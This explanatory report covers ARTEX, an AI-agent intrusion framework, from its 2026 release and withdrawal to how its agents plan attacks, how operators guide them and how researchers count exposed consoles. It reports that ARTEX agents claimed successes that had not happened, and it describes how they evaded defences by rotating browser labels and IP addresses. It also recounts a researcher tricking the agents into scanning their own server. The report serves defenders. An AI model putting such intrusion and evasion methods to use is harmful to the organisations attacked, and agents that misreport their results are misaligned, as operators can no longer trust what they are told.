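# The spread of the ARTEX AI hacking framework after its removal from GitHub

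## What ARTEX is and how it left GitHub

ARTEX is an open-source program that uses artificial intelligence to break into networks. The user names a target and a goal, and several AI agents then carry out the stages of the intrusion, from surveying the target's machines to copying data out of them. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing website, and has said that it was meant for security testing. Criminals and spies also used it. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the FBI dates malicious use to August. The developer took the code down on 8 October.

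ARTEX is an AI attack framework, a program in which agents built on language models plan and run the stages of an intrusion. US government agencies call such programs "agentic offensive frameworks". ARTEX is the best known of them, and according to ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), its name has become a label for the whole class. A news story that blames an attack on ARTEX without explaining how the software was identified may therefore be describing a different framework.

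### Penetration tests and their tools

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system that the system's owner has agreed to and usually paid for. The owner and tester agree in advance which machines may be attacked. The tester then uses the methods a criminal would, in much the same order. The first step is to find out which machines face the internet, what software they run, and who has an account. The tester then uses a known flaw or a guessable password to get onto one machine, widens that access from ordinary user to administrator, and moves on to other machines until something valuable is within reach. A criminal would then take the data, but the tester stops and writes up the route so that the owner can fix the weaknesses.

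Until that last step the two do the same work, so the same software serves both. A test is lawful only if the owner consents, and a scanner can't check for consent. A program that finds a bank's unpatched server for the bank's security staff will also find it for a criminal. The security industry has long had this problem. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) lists Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for penetration testers, among the traditional malicious command-and-control servers, which attackers use to direct machines they have already broken into. A company that sells such a product can at least ask who is buying it, but a developer who publishes the code for anyone to download gives up that check.

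The AI versions also have legitimate users. Security teams run this kind of software against their own defences to find gaps before an attacker does, according to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026). Academics study it too. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and human professionals test a live university network. A server running ARTEX is therefore not in itself evidence of a crime, since it may belong to a security consultant, whose server can look the same from the outside as a criminal's.

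### Agents and the software around them

A language model such as Claude or DeepSeek takes in text and returns text. It can explain how to find a network's weak points, but it cannot connect to anything by itself. An agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools. It acts, reads the result and chooses the next step, without anyone having to type anything between rounds. In an intrusion, the model might first request a survey of the target's machines. The software around it runs a scanner and returns the list. The model then picks a machine with an outdated program and requests a test of the known flaw in that program. If the test fails, the software reports the failure to the model as text, and the model proposes something else.

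ARTEX supplies the software that surrounds an AI model. Adam Meyers, who heads counter-adversary operations at the security company CrowdStrike, calls it a harness. He told ABC News to think of the model as a car's engine and the harness as the body, frame and wheels. ARTEX does not include a model. It connects to outside models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The operator picks the model and can change it later, so an attack may continue even after a model company closes the operator's account.

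Once the operator has connected a model, ARTEX also creates a group of agents with different specialities and divides the work among them, according to Cox's *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026). Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports that the operator can state a goal in ordinary words and that the agents then need little human input. People still pick the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a digest of a notice that the bureau issued in December. The word "autonomous", common in headlines about ARTEX, therefore describes the middle of an attack better than its beginning.

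Meyers told ABC News that AI tools of this kind had introduced no new classes of attack and were doing what human hackers do, only faster and against more targets. Guillaume Valadon, head of cybersecurity research at the firm GitGuardian, said in the same story, figuratively, that even a grandmother without a laptop could use ARTEX, though Meyers noted that the original interface is in Chinese. Both work for companies that sell defences. In the November alert that Greig covered, the FBI said that people with "minimal technical expertise" can use the framework to run complex operations against several targets at once.

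### What a deployment looks like

An operator installs ARTEX on a server they own or rent. The server hosts the console, a web page where the operator enters the target and follows what the agents are doing. The language model typically runs on the computers of a company that charges for its use, and the operator's server sends it a request each time an agent needs to decide on a next step. The target's machines receive the scans, the login attempts and whatever follows if one of those succeeds. They never hold a copy of ARTEX, because the framework runs on the operator's server, as The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) makes clear.

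That arrangement causes much of the difficulty in studying ARTEX. An investigator who searches a victim's computers finds traces of the attack but not the program that ran it. Some operators leave their consoles reachable from the internet, with or without a login, and researchers can search for these exposed consoles and count them. An exposed console shows that somebody has set up ARTEX on that server, but not whom the operator has attacked, if anyone.

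The code itself was kept in a fifth place, a GitHub repository, which is a public page that holds a project's code and the history of every change to it. Any visitor can download the contents. Any GitHub user can also make a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account, and then translate the interface, change the name, add features or alter it in other ways. Open-source projects depend on forks because strangers use them to contribute improvements, but the original author controls only one copy among many. A copy of ARTEX that an operator has already installed can run without the repository.

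### From the release to 8 October 2026

The better-supported release date for ARTEX is July 2026, which both Poireault and ThreatRoundup give. Greig puts the release in August. According to ThreatRoundup, the first known abuse followed within weeks. The FBI dated that abuse to August but did not publish the date until November, so an outsider looking at the repository in August and September would have seen one more security tool among many.

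Autumn-27, the developer of ARTEX, writes in Chinese, and the Wall Street Journal later identified them as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Autumn-27 had made such tools before and also maintains ScopeSentry, a program that finds an organisation's internet-facing machines and scans them for vulnerabilities. That history fits the developer's account of what ARTEX was for, but it does not settle much, because a tool for mapping one's own network works equally well on other people's. Poireault notes that Censys, a company that scans the internet and catalogues what it finds, lists ScopeSentry as a threat too.

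CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), a blog post published on 7 October, was the first to publicly link ARTEX to an attack. CrowdStrike had found infrastructure used in a campaign against South Korean financial institutions in which the attacker stole data. Coker (2026) reported in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that the company had concluded that a Chinese-speaking hacker used ARTEX together with Anthropic's Claude. The break-ins ran from late September into early October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), and were already national news by the time CrowdStrike published its post.

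Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX the next day. In Poireault's chronology, the first attribution was CrowdStrike's post about an attacker whom the company judged, with moderate confidence, to be after money. Microsoft attributed an attack to a group aligned with the Chinese state later in October. On the public record, the developer was therefore reacting to an attack on a bank, and the spying came to light afterwards. The Hacker News has written that security companies had already tied the framework to state-aligned intrusions when it was withdrawn, but this seems to conflate the two attributions.

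### The author's statement

The developer, Autumn-27, explained the decision in a statement on GitHub dated 8 October. In passages quoted by Cox, the developer wrote that ARTEX had "recently been misused by malicious actors", denied any association with the attacks and called malicious use of the tool "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer had meant it to help companies and other organisations test and improve their security, according to the version of the statement in The Straits Times. The developer opposed illegal use of the software and accepted no responsibility for it.

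The developer, Autumn-27, said that ARTEX would become closed source, meaning that the code would be kept private from then on. The public would get no further versions, and existing users would get no maintenance or support. The developer also wrote that the project "will no longer be updated", which leaves it unclear whether private work was to continue or "closed source" just meant that the page was coming down. Either way, the commitment covered only what Autumn-27 would publish in future and did not affect the copies that other people already had.

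The denial is hard to assess because it rests on the developer's word. CrowdStrike's findings, as Reuters summarised them, do not contradict it, since the suspect is someone who used ARTEX and the report does not accuse its maker. Reuters noted that the developer's statement did not explicitly address the South Korean banks, so the connection between CrowdStrike's post and the withdrawal is an inference from the timing and from the developer's reference to recent misuse. The inference is still strong, because the two events were one day apart.

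### Who took the code down

The evidence suggests that the developer removed ARTEX from GitHub. Cox, Greig, Poireault and The Hacker News all attribute the removal to the developer, though news reports often say that ARTEX "was taken down", which can sound as if GitHub had banned it. Reuters reports only that its journalists found the page gone when they checked by 9 October. The Reuters report and the articles by Greig and Poireault contain no statement from GitHub.

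Two later observations fit the same reading. On 23 November the developer's statement was still up on the Autumn-27 account, so GitHub had not closed the account. Several other people were distributing ARTEX on GitHub that same day, according to Cox (2026), who talked to them for *I'm not going to remove the repository*. Such open distribution would be surprising if GitHub had banned the program six weeks earlier, in October.

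A platform that decides a program breaks its rules can remove the copies on its own site along with the original, but an author can delete only their own repository. The reports show only that kind of deletion on 8 October.

On 4 December The Hacker News reported 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the withdrawal. Two days later Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, relayed a New York Times report in which officials tied the framework to break-ins at the CIA and FBI. By then a second framework, CyberStrikeAI, had also lost its official open-source version after attackers abused it (The Hacker News, *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI*, 2026). It is still unclear how many of the ARTEX consoles belong to attackers, and whether the withdrawal slowed the framework's spread, hastened it or made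 no difference.

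## What the code and its copies show about how ARTEX works

Autumn-27 published ARTEX's code in July and others were still sharing copies in November, so researchers have been able to study the program as well as the attacks. They based their descriptions on the software, its forks, and copies that attackers left open to outsiders. They agree on the main design but disagree about how much of an intrusion ARTEX can finish without help.

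### The parts of the program

Autumn-27 wrote ARTEX in Go, a programming language whose projects usually compile into a single executable file. According to Poireault, the program includes its own web console, so starting ARTEX also starts the website used to control it. Every copy has much the same website, which later helped researchers count copies remotely.

An operator can connect ARTEX to many outside models. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the alert of 13 November, lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. An operator can also combine models. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a spying group that ran the framework with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX and stopped updating the software around the model, but an old copy should still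 become more capable if its operator connects a newer model.

ARTEX's agents run on the same commercial models that people use to write emails and code, although the FBI's alert calls them "specialized super intelligence (SI) agents". In frameworks of this kind, the software makes an agent a specialist by giving it specific instructions and tools, so the same model can serve as planner in one request and password tester in the next.

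The tools are mostly ordinary too. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a report by Cisco's threat research group, Cisco Talos, notes that AI attack frameworks run free security programs such as nmap, which maps the machines on a network, and nuclei, which tests them for known flaws. They also use outside services, including some that solve the puzzles websites use to block bots and others that route traffic through home internet connections. The report cites Hephaestus as a framework that uses the whole range. ARTEX can add tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software.

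Poireault calls ARTEX a command-and-control platform, while Cisco Talos finds that it comes with no traditional command-and-control framework, but the two use the term differently. ARTEX gives orders to its own agents, whereas a traditional command-and-control server directs hacked machines and keeps the connection to them open, for weeks if necessary. Operators who want such a server have to add one, and Cisco Talos has seen ARTEX running beside programs made for the purpose, such as VShell and AdaptixC2.

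### One job from beginning to end

According to Cisco Talos, the operator enters a target and an objective, a planner agent splits the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. Talos says the framework stores what they learn in a shared graph, a set of linked records of the target's machines, the weaknesses found so far and the progress of each task. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), a commentary on CrowdStrike's report about the spying group, describes the same arrangement with a main agent above the planner and workers.

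Suppose an operator names a retailer and asks for its customer records. The graph is nearly empty, so the planner first sets tasks to survey which machines the retailer has on the internet and what they run. A worker takes one of these tasks, reads the results of a scan and picks out, say, an old website where suppliers submit invoices. That website goes into the graph, and the planner can now set narrower tasks, with one worker testing the site for known flaws and another looking for passwords previously leaked from the retailer.

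Most of these attempts will probably fail. A worker can retry a failed test in a different form or report a dead end. Trent writes that ARTEX plans again when a path fails. In this example, it might give up on the supplier website and turn to the retailer's mail server. If a test succeeds, ARTEX also adds the new access to the graph, which makes new tasks possible. The cycle then repeats from inside the network.

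The supplier website is a realistic choice. According to the FBI, ARTEX is especially good at finding systems that get less attention than a company's main applications, such as partner portals, staff applications and old services that nobody has switched off. A human attacker with limited time might skip most of these, but agents can check them all because each additional check takes only a little computing time.

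The alert also shows that when ARTEX obtained login details for cloud services, it tested what each set allowed with quick trial requests, some of which only checked whether an action would be permitted. The results determine which tasks are worth setting next. For example, an account that can start new machines is worth pursuing because it may lead to administrator rights, while one that can only read a single folder offers almost no further access.

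The framework needs the graph because a language model does not remember one request when it receives the next, so the software has to send it the relevant history every time. Workers that run at the same time also cannot see each other's results, so they need a shared record if, for example, one finds a password that would open a machine where another is stuck. Resending the history means the models have to process a lot of text. According to Trent, the planning alone in one intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, the word fragments in which models take in text. That is on the order of a billion words, and much of it was presumably the same information sent repeatedly with small changes.

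### What the operator still decides

The FBI and Cisco Talos both describe ARTEX as needing little human input once a job is under way, but the operator can still be fairly active.

The spying campaign is the best example because the attackers' server intermittently exposed transcripts of the agents' work. Trent reports that the operator wrote instructions in Chinese and stepped in at decision points, for example to tell the agents when to place a web shell on a server and when to extract administrators' passwords. At a pharmaceutical company, the operator had them look for Windows machines that did not run CrowdStrike's security software. CrowdStrike published this detail, which makes its product look good, but the company had recovered the operator's own wording.

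These choices set the direction of the work, and the agents ran the commands. Trent, citing comments to the press, puts their rate at more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person at a keyboard. At one command every two or three seconds, nobody can have been approving each step. An operator watching the console can redirect or stop the work, but will learn of most actions only after they have happened.

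### How this differs from a scanner or a script

A conventional vulnerability scanner runs the same list of checks on every network and reports which ones matched. A person then has to work out what the results mean. An attack script goes further by carrying out a series of steps in order, but its author has to foresee what each step will return. If a login page has an extra field that the author did not expect, the script stops or carries on uselessly.

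In older attack frameworks, according to AppSec Santa, a website about security tools, the user picks a module and the program runs it. By its account, PentestGPT could read a scan in 2023 and suggest what to do next, but the user still typed every command. Over the following two years agents began to run commands themselves, sometimes with a person approving each step. Frameworks in which several specialised agents work in parallel came next, and ARTEX is one of these. The number of open-source agents for offensive security has also grown, from fewer than five before the release of GPT-4 to roughly seventy in March 2026, according to a census by the firm Hadrian cited by FireCompass, a company that sells automated security testing.

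ARTEX still runs scanners, but it differs from them in what happens between one tool and the next. A worker can read an unexpected error message and try something else. It can also connect two findings that mean little separately, such as a staff list on one server and a login page on another. FireCompass considers the better agents to work more like a human tester than a scanner. The company has a commercial reason to think so, but its description fits the cycle that Cisco Talos sets out.

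This flexibility makes ARTEX less reliable than a scanner. A scanner's check gives the same answer each time under the same conditions, but a language model may misread the output or take a different route on a second run. Poireault mentions that Check Point, another security company, found ARTEX agents reporting successes that had not happened. An operator has to check such reports, and the planner may meanwhile base further tasks on access that does not exist.

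### What 184 builds had in common

The original repository shows only what Autumn-27 wrote. ReversingLabs, a company that analyses malicious software, looked at what other people were running by examining 184 operator builds from 11 forks, The Hacker News reports. A build is a finished program made from a particular version of the code, so two builds from one fork can differ in their settings or in small additions. The Hacker News does not explain how ReversingLabs obtained the builds. This matters because the 184 builds are a small part of the copies in use and may over-represent operators who were careless enough to be noticed.

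Forks differ most plainly in name and language. One is an English translation, and others have new names, such as ScopeWeaver and ARTEX-Pro, which the FBI describes as a commercial edition. But all builds have the same favicon, the small icon that a website sends to the browser, and The Hacker News argues that the agents' behaviour also carries over between forks.

Part of that behaviour makes the agents harder to block. ReversingLabs found that they changed details that could identify them during password spraying, an attack that tries a few likely passwords on many accounts. A program that visits a website normally sends a short label, called a user agent, that identifies the browser. The ARTEX agents changed this label with each burst of login attempts, so blocking one label would not stop the next burst. When a defender blocked their IP address, the agents replaced it within minutes.

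A fixed rule can change the label with every burst, whether or not anyone is watching, so this doesn't require intelligence. Replacing a blocked address requires the software to detect the block, but conventional attack programs can do that too. The finding is therefore good evidence that lists of addresses go out of date quickly, but weaker evidence that the agents reasoned about their opponents. The operator also needs a supply of new addresses and most likely pays for it.

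Changing the browser label does not fully disguise ARTEX's traffic. The Hacker News gives login attempts at exact one-second intervals as an example of behaviour that persists across forks. The FBI also calls the traffic noisy, but is concerned that an attack may be over before anyone responds to the alarms.

### What remains on a victim's machine

The planner, the workers, the graph and the scanners all run on the operator's server, so an antivirus program that searches the target's disks for ARTEX will not find it. The attack can still leave traces, because an agent that gets into a server needs a way to run commands there. The FBI's list of observed activity includes web shells, new administrator accounts and freely available remote-control programs. Human attackers have used all of these for years, so they are evidence of a break-in but not of which software chose the steps.

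Investigators can sometimes identify ARTEX by its name. Trent passes on CrowdStrike's advice to search for commands containing "artx" or "artex", and for cloud roles (sets of permissions in a cloud account) whose names start with "artx". An operator or the maintainer of a fork could presumably change these names, so their absence proves little. An investigator who has only the victim's computers will often have to infer ARTEX from the speed and pattern of the activity. The operator's server, if found, is much better evidence.

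### PentAGI, Cairn and HexStrike AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Google's incident-response company Mandiant and published on 30 October, treats ARTEX as one of a class of similar frameworks and gives defenders guidance against the whole class. The group had reported in September that the more advanced attackers were starting to move from simple prompting of language models to workflows run by agents.

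PentAGI seems the closest to ARTEX in design. AppSec Santa says it also divides the work among specialised agents, and Cisco Talos describes a web interface where the operator can follow the agents and see the whole attack chain as a graph. Cisco Talos found more than 700 copies of PentAGI that anyone on the internet could reach.

Unlike ARTEX, HexStrike AI connects to programs that the user may already have, such as the coding assistant Claude Code, and gives them access to security tools. FireCompass calls it "plumbing". An attacker can therefore leave the planning to a general-purpose assistant instead of using a dedicated planner. The company behind that assistant could notice the misuse, but so could a company that rents a model to an ARTEX operator.

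Cairn is another open-source agent framework. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers used Cairn to break into organisations in those sectors autonomously. The Hacker News groups ARTEX with Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI because a defence built around the name of one framework misses the others. Removing any one of them from GitHub could also have had only a limited effect, since an attacker who lost access to ARTEX had alternatives.

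### What a program can attempt and how often it succeeds

Code analysis can show that ARTEX is able to attempt a particular step. Whether the step works depends on the target's defences and the model the operator has connected, neither of which is in the code. In one example from the FBI's list, ARTEX tried several ways of moving from a machine it had already reached to the servers that manage the network's accounts, but security software on the victim's machines blocked them.

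This may be why the accounts disagree about how far the automation goes, since an intrusion in which a person gives a handful of instructions can be called either automated or assisted. The FBI says ARTEX automates phases of an intrusion from the first survey to the theft of data. Cisco Talos, writing on the same day, reports that frameworks of this kind have already automated the full chain of attack, but it also describes independent movement through a network, followed by the selection and theft of data, as a likely future development. Trent says ARTEX already moves between machines, with an operator who steps in along the way.

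It is also unclear how much the elaborate design contributes. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) points out that recent papers on autonomous penetration testing report high benchmark scores for systems that add many components to a leading model. These systems often differ in both the components and the model, so it is hard to tell which produced the score. The problem is greater with ARTEX because each operator chooses the model. A copy that fails with a cheap model may later succeed against the same target with a better one, with no change to its code.

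## The count of 8,427 exposed consoles

Intezer, a security company, found 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles between 1 June and 24 November 2026, the largest count so far. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October.

The Hacker News published the figures on 4 December. Its article credits "researchers tracking the framework" and links to a post on Intezer's website. The link includes a tag that lets Intezer count readers who come from the article, so the company may have been involved in the article. According to Intezer's *Security is in our DNA*, a page about its own practices, the company has an AI platform for security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's network for attacks. News that thousands of AI attack consoles are online is good for that business. However, the underlying records belong to another company, Validin, and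 other researchers with access to them could repeat the search.

### How the search worked

Validin crawls the internet, visiting many servers and storing what each one sends back. A researcher can use the old records to see what a server was showing in August, even if its owner has since shut it down, whereas a scan that begins in November finds only what is still online. Few people had any reason to look for ARTEX before 7 October, when CrowdStrike connected it with the attacks on South Korean banks. With Validin's records, Intezer could go back to 1 June, before the release, and follow the framework from the start.

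Intezer identified the consoles by their shared favicon because a search for the name would have missed renamed forks. People who translate ARTEX's menus or rename it have little reason to change its icon.

About three-quarters of the consoles were on ARTEX's default port, the numbered entrance to a server that the software uses unless its operator changes it. The rest were on other ports, so Validin's records cover more than the default. But a server has more than 65,000 ports, and a crawler that visits much of the internet cannot try every one on every machine, so the true share of consoles on unusual ports may be larger than a quarter.

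Intezer counted IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. Each address where the icon appeared counted as one console, no matter how many days it was seen there. A console is classed as before or after the withdrawal by the date of its first sighting.

### The growth before 8 October

The Hacker News reports fewer than 10 new consoles a week in August and between 900 and 1,300 a week after the repository came down. These figures leave out September, so they don't show that the weekly number jumped a hundredfold when Autumn-27 removed the code. Intezer's totals allow an estimate for that month.

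Subtracting 7,596 from 8,427 leaves 831 consoles that appeared before the withdrawal. ARTEX came out in July. If July was no busier than August, fewer than 90 consoles appeared in those two months, so more than 740 appeared between 1 September and 8 October.

| Period | Length in weeks | New consoles | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July to 31 August | 8.9 | fewer than 90 | fewer than 10 |
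| 1 September to 8 October | 5.4 | more than 740 | more than 135 |
| 9 October to 24 November | 6.7 | 7,596 | about 1,130 |

The last row is also a check on the published figures, since an average of 1,130 a week falls inside the reported range.

New consoles were therefore appearing more than 13 times as fast in the weeks before the withdrawal as in August. The rate just before 8 October was probably well above the average for the period. If the weekly number started at just under 10 at the end of August and grew by the same factor every week, it would have had to double about once a week to produce 740 consoles, and it would have reached roughly 500 a week by 8 October. The rate after the withdrawal would then have been only about twice the rate just before it. The real growth was surely less smooth, but any realistic path from 10 a week to a total of 740 is steep.

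News of attacks cannot explain much of this rise. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reports that seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. But the public did not learn of ARTEX's part in them until CrowdStrike's post, one day before the withdrawal. People who installed ARTEX in September must have heard of it some other way, perhaps from other users or while browsing GitHub. It was already spreading quickly as an ordinary open-source project. The count alone cannot show whether it would have kept spreading at the same pace if the code had stayed up.

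The dates are inexact because Validin's crawler finds a console some time after its operator starts it. Some of the consoles it first saw after 8 October were therefore already running by then. At 500 new consoles a week, a three-day delay would wrongly place about 200 consoles after that date. Growth before the withdrawal would then be even steeper than the table shows.

Validin could also have distorted the figures if it began to visit ARTEX's default port more often once the framework was in the news, because consoles that had been running for weeks would have shown up as new. That would have caused a burst of discoveries in October, followed by a drop as the backlog ran out. The reported rate stayed at 900 or more for almost seven weeks, so a backlog probably explains only a small part of that rate.

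### How long a console stays online

Half of the consoles were reachable for less than 8 days and half for longer. This median does not imply that most of the consoles online today will be gone by the end of next week.

About 4,200 consoles were online in the final week of the data. The highest number of new consoles Intezer found in any week after the withdrawal was about 1,300, so at least 2,900 of the 4,200, or about 70%, had appeared in an earlier week. At most 2,600 had appeared in the last two weeks, so at least 1,600 had already lasted more than a week. Both results are minimums because they assume that each of the last two weeks matched that peak and that every new console from the first was still online in the second. Many of the newer consoles will also have kept running after the data ended, so most of the consoles online in the final week very probably outlasted the 8-day median.

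This is possible because an ARTEX console that stays up for two months is far more likely to be online on a given day than one that stays up for two days. A more extreme example is a hostel with ten permanent residents and one extra bed that goes to a different traveller every night. Over a year, the hostel has 375 guests with a median stay of one night, but on any given night ten of the eleven guests are permanent residents.

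The average life of a console must also be well above the median. About 3,000 consoles carried over into the final week, and about 1,100 new ones were appearing each week. At that rate, 3,000 would stay online only if the average console lasted nearly three weeks.

The median is probably too low. About half of the counted consoles were still online in the last week, so Intezer had recorded when they started but not when they stopped. A console that first appeared on 20 November could have a recorded life of at most five days, even if it stayed online for another month. Statistical methods can correct for this, but The Hacker News does not mention one.

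The cut-off has a larger effect on another published result, the count of 1,458 consoles that stayed up for 30 days or more. That is 17% of the total, but the total includes consoles that appeared after about 25 October, too late to reach 30 days before the data ended. At the reported weekly rates, roughly 3,000 to 4,000 consoles appeared early enough, including the 831 from before the withdrawal. Between a third and a half of those stayed up for at least 30 days.

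Moves between servers also make the recorded lifespans too short, since an operator who rents a new server every week shows up as a series of one-week consoles. Other lifespans may be too long if Intezer measured from the first sighting to the last. A console that was up for one day in October and one day in November would then appear to have run for a month.

A defender's list of console addresses therefore goes out of date more slowly than the median suggests. But the agents can send their traffic through other addresses, so an attack may never come from the console's address.

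### Interface languages

Among the consoles with a readable page title, 80% had a Chinese interface, 19% an English one and about 1% a Korean one. The Hacker News cautions that this is the language of the build, which may differ from the operator's own. Browsers can translate web pages automatically, so an operator does not have to read Chinese to use the original version. The Korean-language consoles could belong to people attacking Korean companies or to Korean security staff studying the program after the bank attacks.

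The split is more useful as evidence of which copies people installed. The English translation appeared on GitHub on the day of the withdrawal. If the consoles without a readable title divide in the same way as the rest, about 6,700 of the 8,427 had the Chinese interface. Even if all 831 early consoles were Chinese, about 5,900 of the 7,596 that appeared after the withdrawal were too, or 78%. The English translation therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the later consoles.

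### The comparison with other frameworks

Intezer used the same method to count other AI attack frameworks over the same months. The Hacker News reports that ARTEX had the highest count by a wide margin, although it was the newest. PentAGI and Cairn were already online before 1 June, so their totals leave out any copies that operators had shut down by then. ARTEX's total has no such gap because its whole public history falls within the period.

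Other measurements also put ARTEX ahead of other frameworks. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), a report by a nonprofit that scans the internet every day, put ARTEX at around 70% of exposed frameworks on most days in the week to 23 November, with CyberStrikeAI at around 500 consoles. Cisco Talos found at least 700 copies of PentAGI, which is also far below Intezer's figure for ARTEX.

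Searching for icons favours frameworks that come with a web page. HexStrike AI, for example, works through programs such as Claude Code, so people can use it without putting a console online. The Hacker News calls ARTEX the most widely deployed framework of its kind, but Intezer measured exposure. A framework that people run on their own laptops could have many users and hardly appear in such a count.

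### Errors in the total

When an operator moves a console to a new server, it usually gets a new IP address, and Intezer counts it again. Attackers have reason to move, for instance when a hosting company closes their account. One who changed servers every week after the withdrawal would account for about seven of the 8,427 consoles. The figure of 4,200 for the final week includes fewer repeat counts, since few operators would move more than once in seven days, so it is the better guide to how many consoles exist at one time. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) also distinguishes between all the systems found and those still live. In early November, the company found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were still live.

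Many of the consoles also belong to researchers and penetration testers, as The Hacker News acknowledges. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes one research use. Joensen's security firm, Baldur, ran ARTEX against its own domain to find out whether it could trick the agents into attacking the server they were running on. Baldur set up a web address that looked like part of the target but led back to that server, and the agents began building tools to scan the server. Intezer's search counts any console used for such an experiment if it is reachable from the internet.

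The share of consoles run by researchers has probably grown since early October. CrowdStrike's post gave security companies a new reason to install ARTEX, because any company that wanted to sell protection against it needed a copy to test. Some of the 7,596 later consoles must be theirs, so the number of attackers' consoles may have grown more slowly than the total.

Other consoles could be honeypots, decoy servers that researchers often set up to record what attackers do to them. A decoy page with the ARTEX icon and nothing behind it would be easy to make. The Hacker News does not mention decoys, and there is no good way to estimate their number from the count.

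The search also misses some consoles, including those that operators have hidden. If an operator configures a server to accept connections only from certain addresses or through a private network, a crawler receives neither the page nor the icon. Attackers have a stronger motive to do this than people with nothing to hide, although security professionals also know how to lock down a server. The count probably misses the most skilled attackers more often than other operators.

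Intezer's total also leaves out forks with a different icon, and a search by icon can't show how many there are. It includes AntiFox, a fork that Shadowserver counts separately, only if the maintainer kept the original icon. Attackers have more reason to change the icon now that security companies have explained how they recognise ARTEX, so the count could fall in the coming months even if just as many people are using the framework.

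Nobody has measured these errors, so 8,427 could be too high or too low. The increase is much more certain. About 4,200 addresses had the icon in the last week, five times as many as in the whole period before the withdrawal, and operators moving between servers could not have caused that increase by themselves.

### Consoles and attacks

The operator of an exposed console may not have connected a language model or named a target. Some people surely installed the program out of curiosity and lost interest, which would fit the large number of consoles that disappeared within about a week. But at the rate of 1,500 commands an hour that Trent cites, an operator could also do a lot of damage in an afternoon and then delete the server.

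The number of consoles is not the number of operators either. One person can run several at once, and a group can share one.

Shadowserver has some evidence of how many operators attack strangers. Between 9 and 23 November, its honeypots received traffic from more than 80 IP addresses that were running any AI attack framework, about 2% of the roughly 4,000 exposed frameworks in its daily scans. Some of those addresses may have belonged to researchers surveying the internet. But an attacker targeting one chosen company has no reason to touch a honeypot, and the count misses attackers who send their traffic through other addresses. The true share of hostile operators is therefore probably higher than 2%, perhaps much higher.

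## What two smaller scans found, and why the totals differ

Censys, the internet-scanning company, found 1,465 servers with an exposed ARTEX console on 3 and 4 November 2026. Check Point published a figure of 2,557 the same week. Both are far below the 8,427 consoles Intezer had counted by 24 November, partly because the three companies counted different things. Censys also recorded what else was running on the servers, which gives some idea of who was using them.

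### Two blocks of identical servers

Lake (2026) gives the total of 1,465 in *ARTEX*, a post on Censys's website. Poireault reports that Silas Cutler, the Censys researcher who did the work, found about 650 of these servers in two blocks of identically configured hosting. The remaining deployments, roughly 815, look different from one another.

*Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026), a blog post for a company that sells server monitoring, describes the two blocks in more detail. The larger block has 493 consoles at one hosting company, spread across 13 ranges of 256 addresses, all with the same ports open. The smaller has 157 consoles at a second company, on servers that share a control panel and mail software. Censys concluded that someone was probably renting servers in bulk and installing ARTEX from a template. It does not say that the hosting companies run the consoles.

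Bulk renting is the simplest explanation, but a reseller could instead be offering servers with ARTEX already installed, each perhaps to a different customer. A single machine can also answer at many addresses, so some of the 650 could be one console counted repeatedly, or decoys.

If Censys is right, one buyer accounts for up to 44% of its total. The same servers would make up about 9% of the 7,596 consoles that Intezer first saw after the withdrawal, assuming Intezer's search found all of them in that period. A single customer could therefore add several hundred consoles to a week's figures, so a jump in consoles need not mean a similar jump in the number of people using ARTEX.

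The figure of 815 is a better guide to the number of operators than 1,465, but it is not a count of them. Someone who rents three servers from three companies and sets each one up differently would be counted three times.

### What else was running on the servers

Censys found at least one other tool that it classes as a threat on 155 of the servers, or 10.6%. Poireault lists other AI attack frameworks, programs for surveying networks, command-and-control servers such as VShell and Cobalt Strike, and tunnelling tools, which carry traffic through a firewall inside a permitted connection.

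The share is probably higher outside the two blocks. If the servers in each block really are identical, a threat tool on one would be on all of them. But even the smaller block has 157 servers, more than the 155 on which Censys found threat tools. All 155 would then be among the other 815 or so deployments, or about 19% of them.

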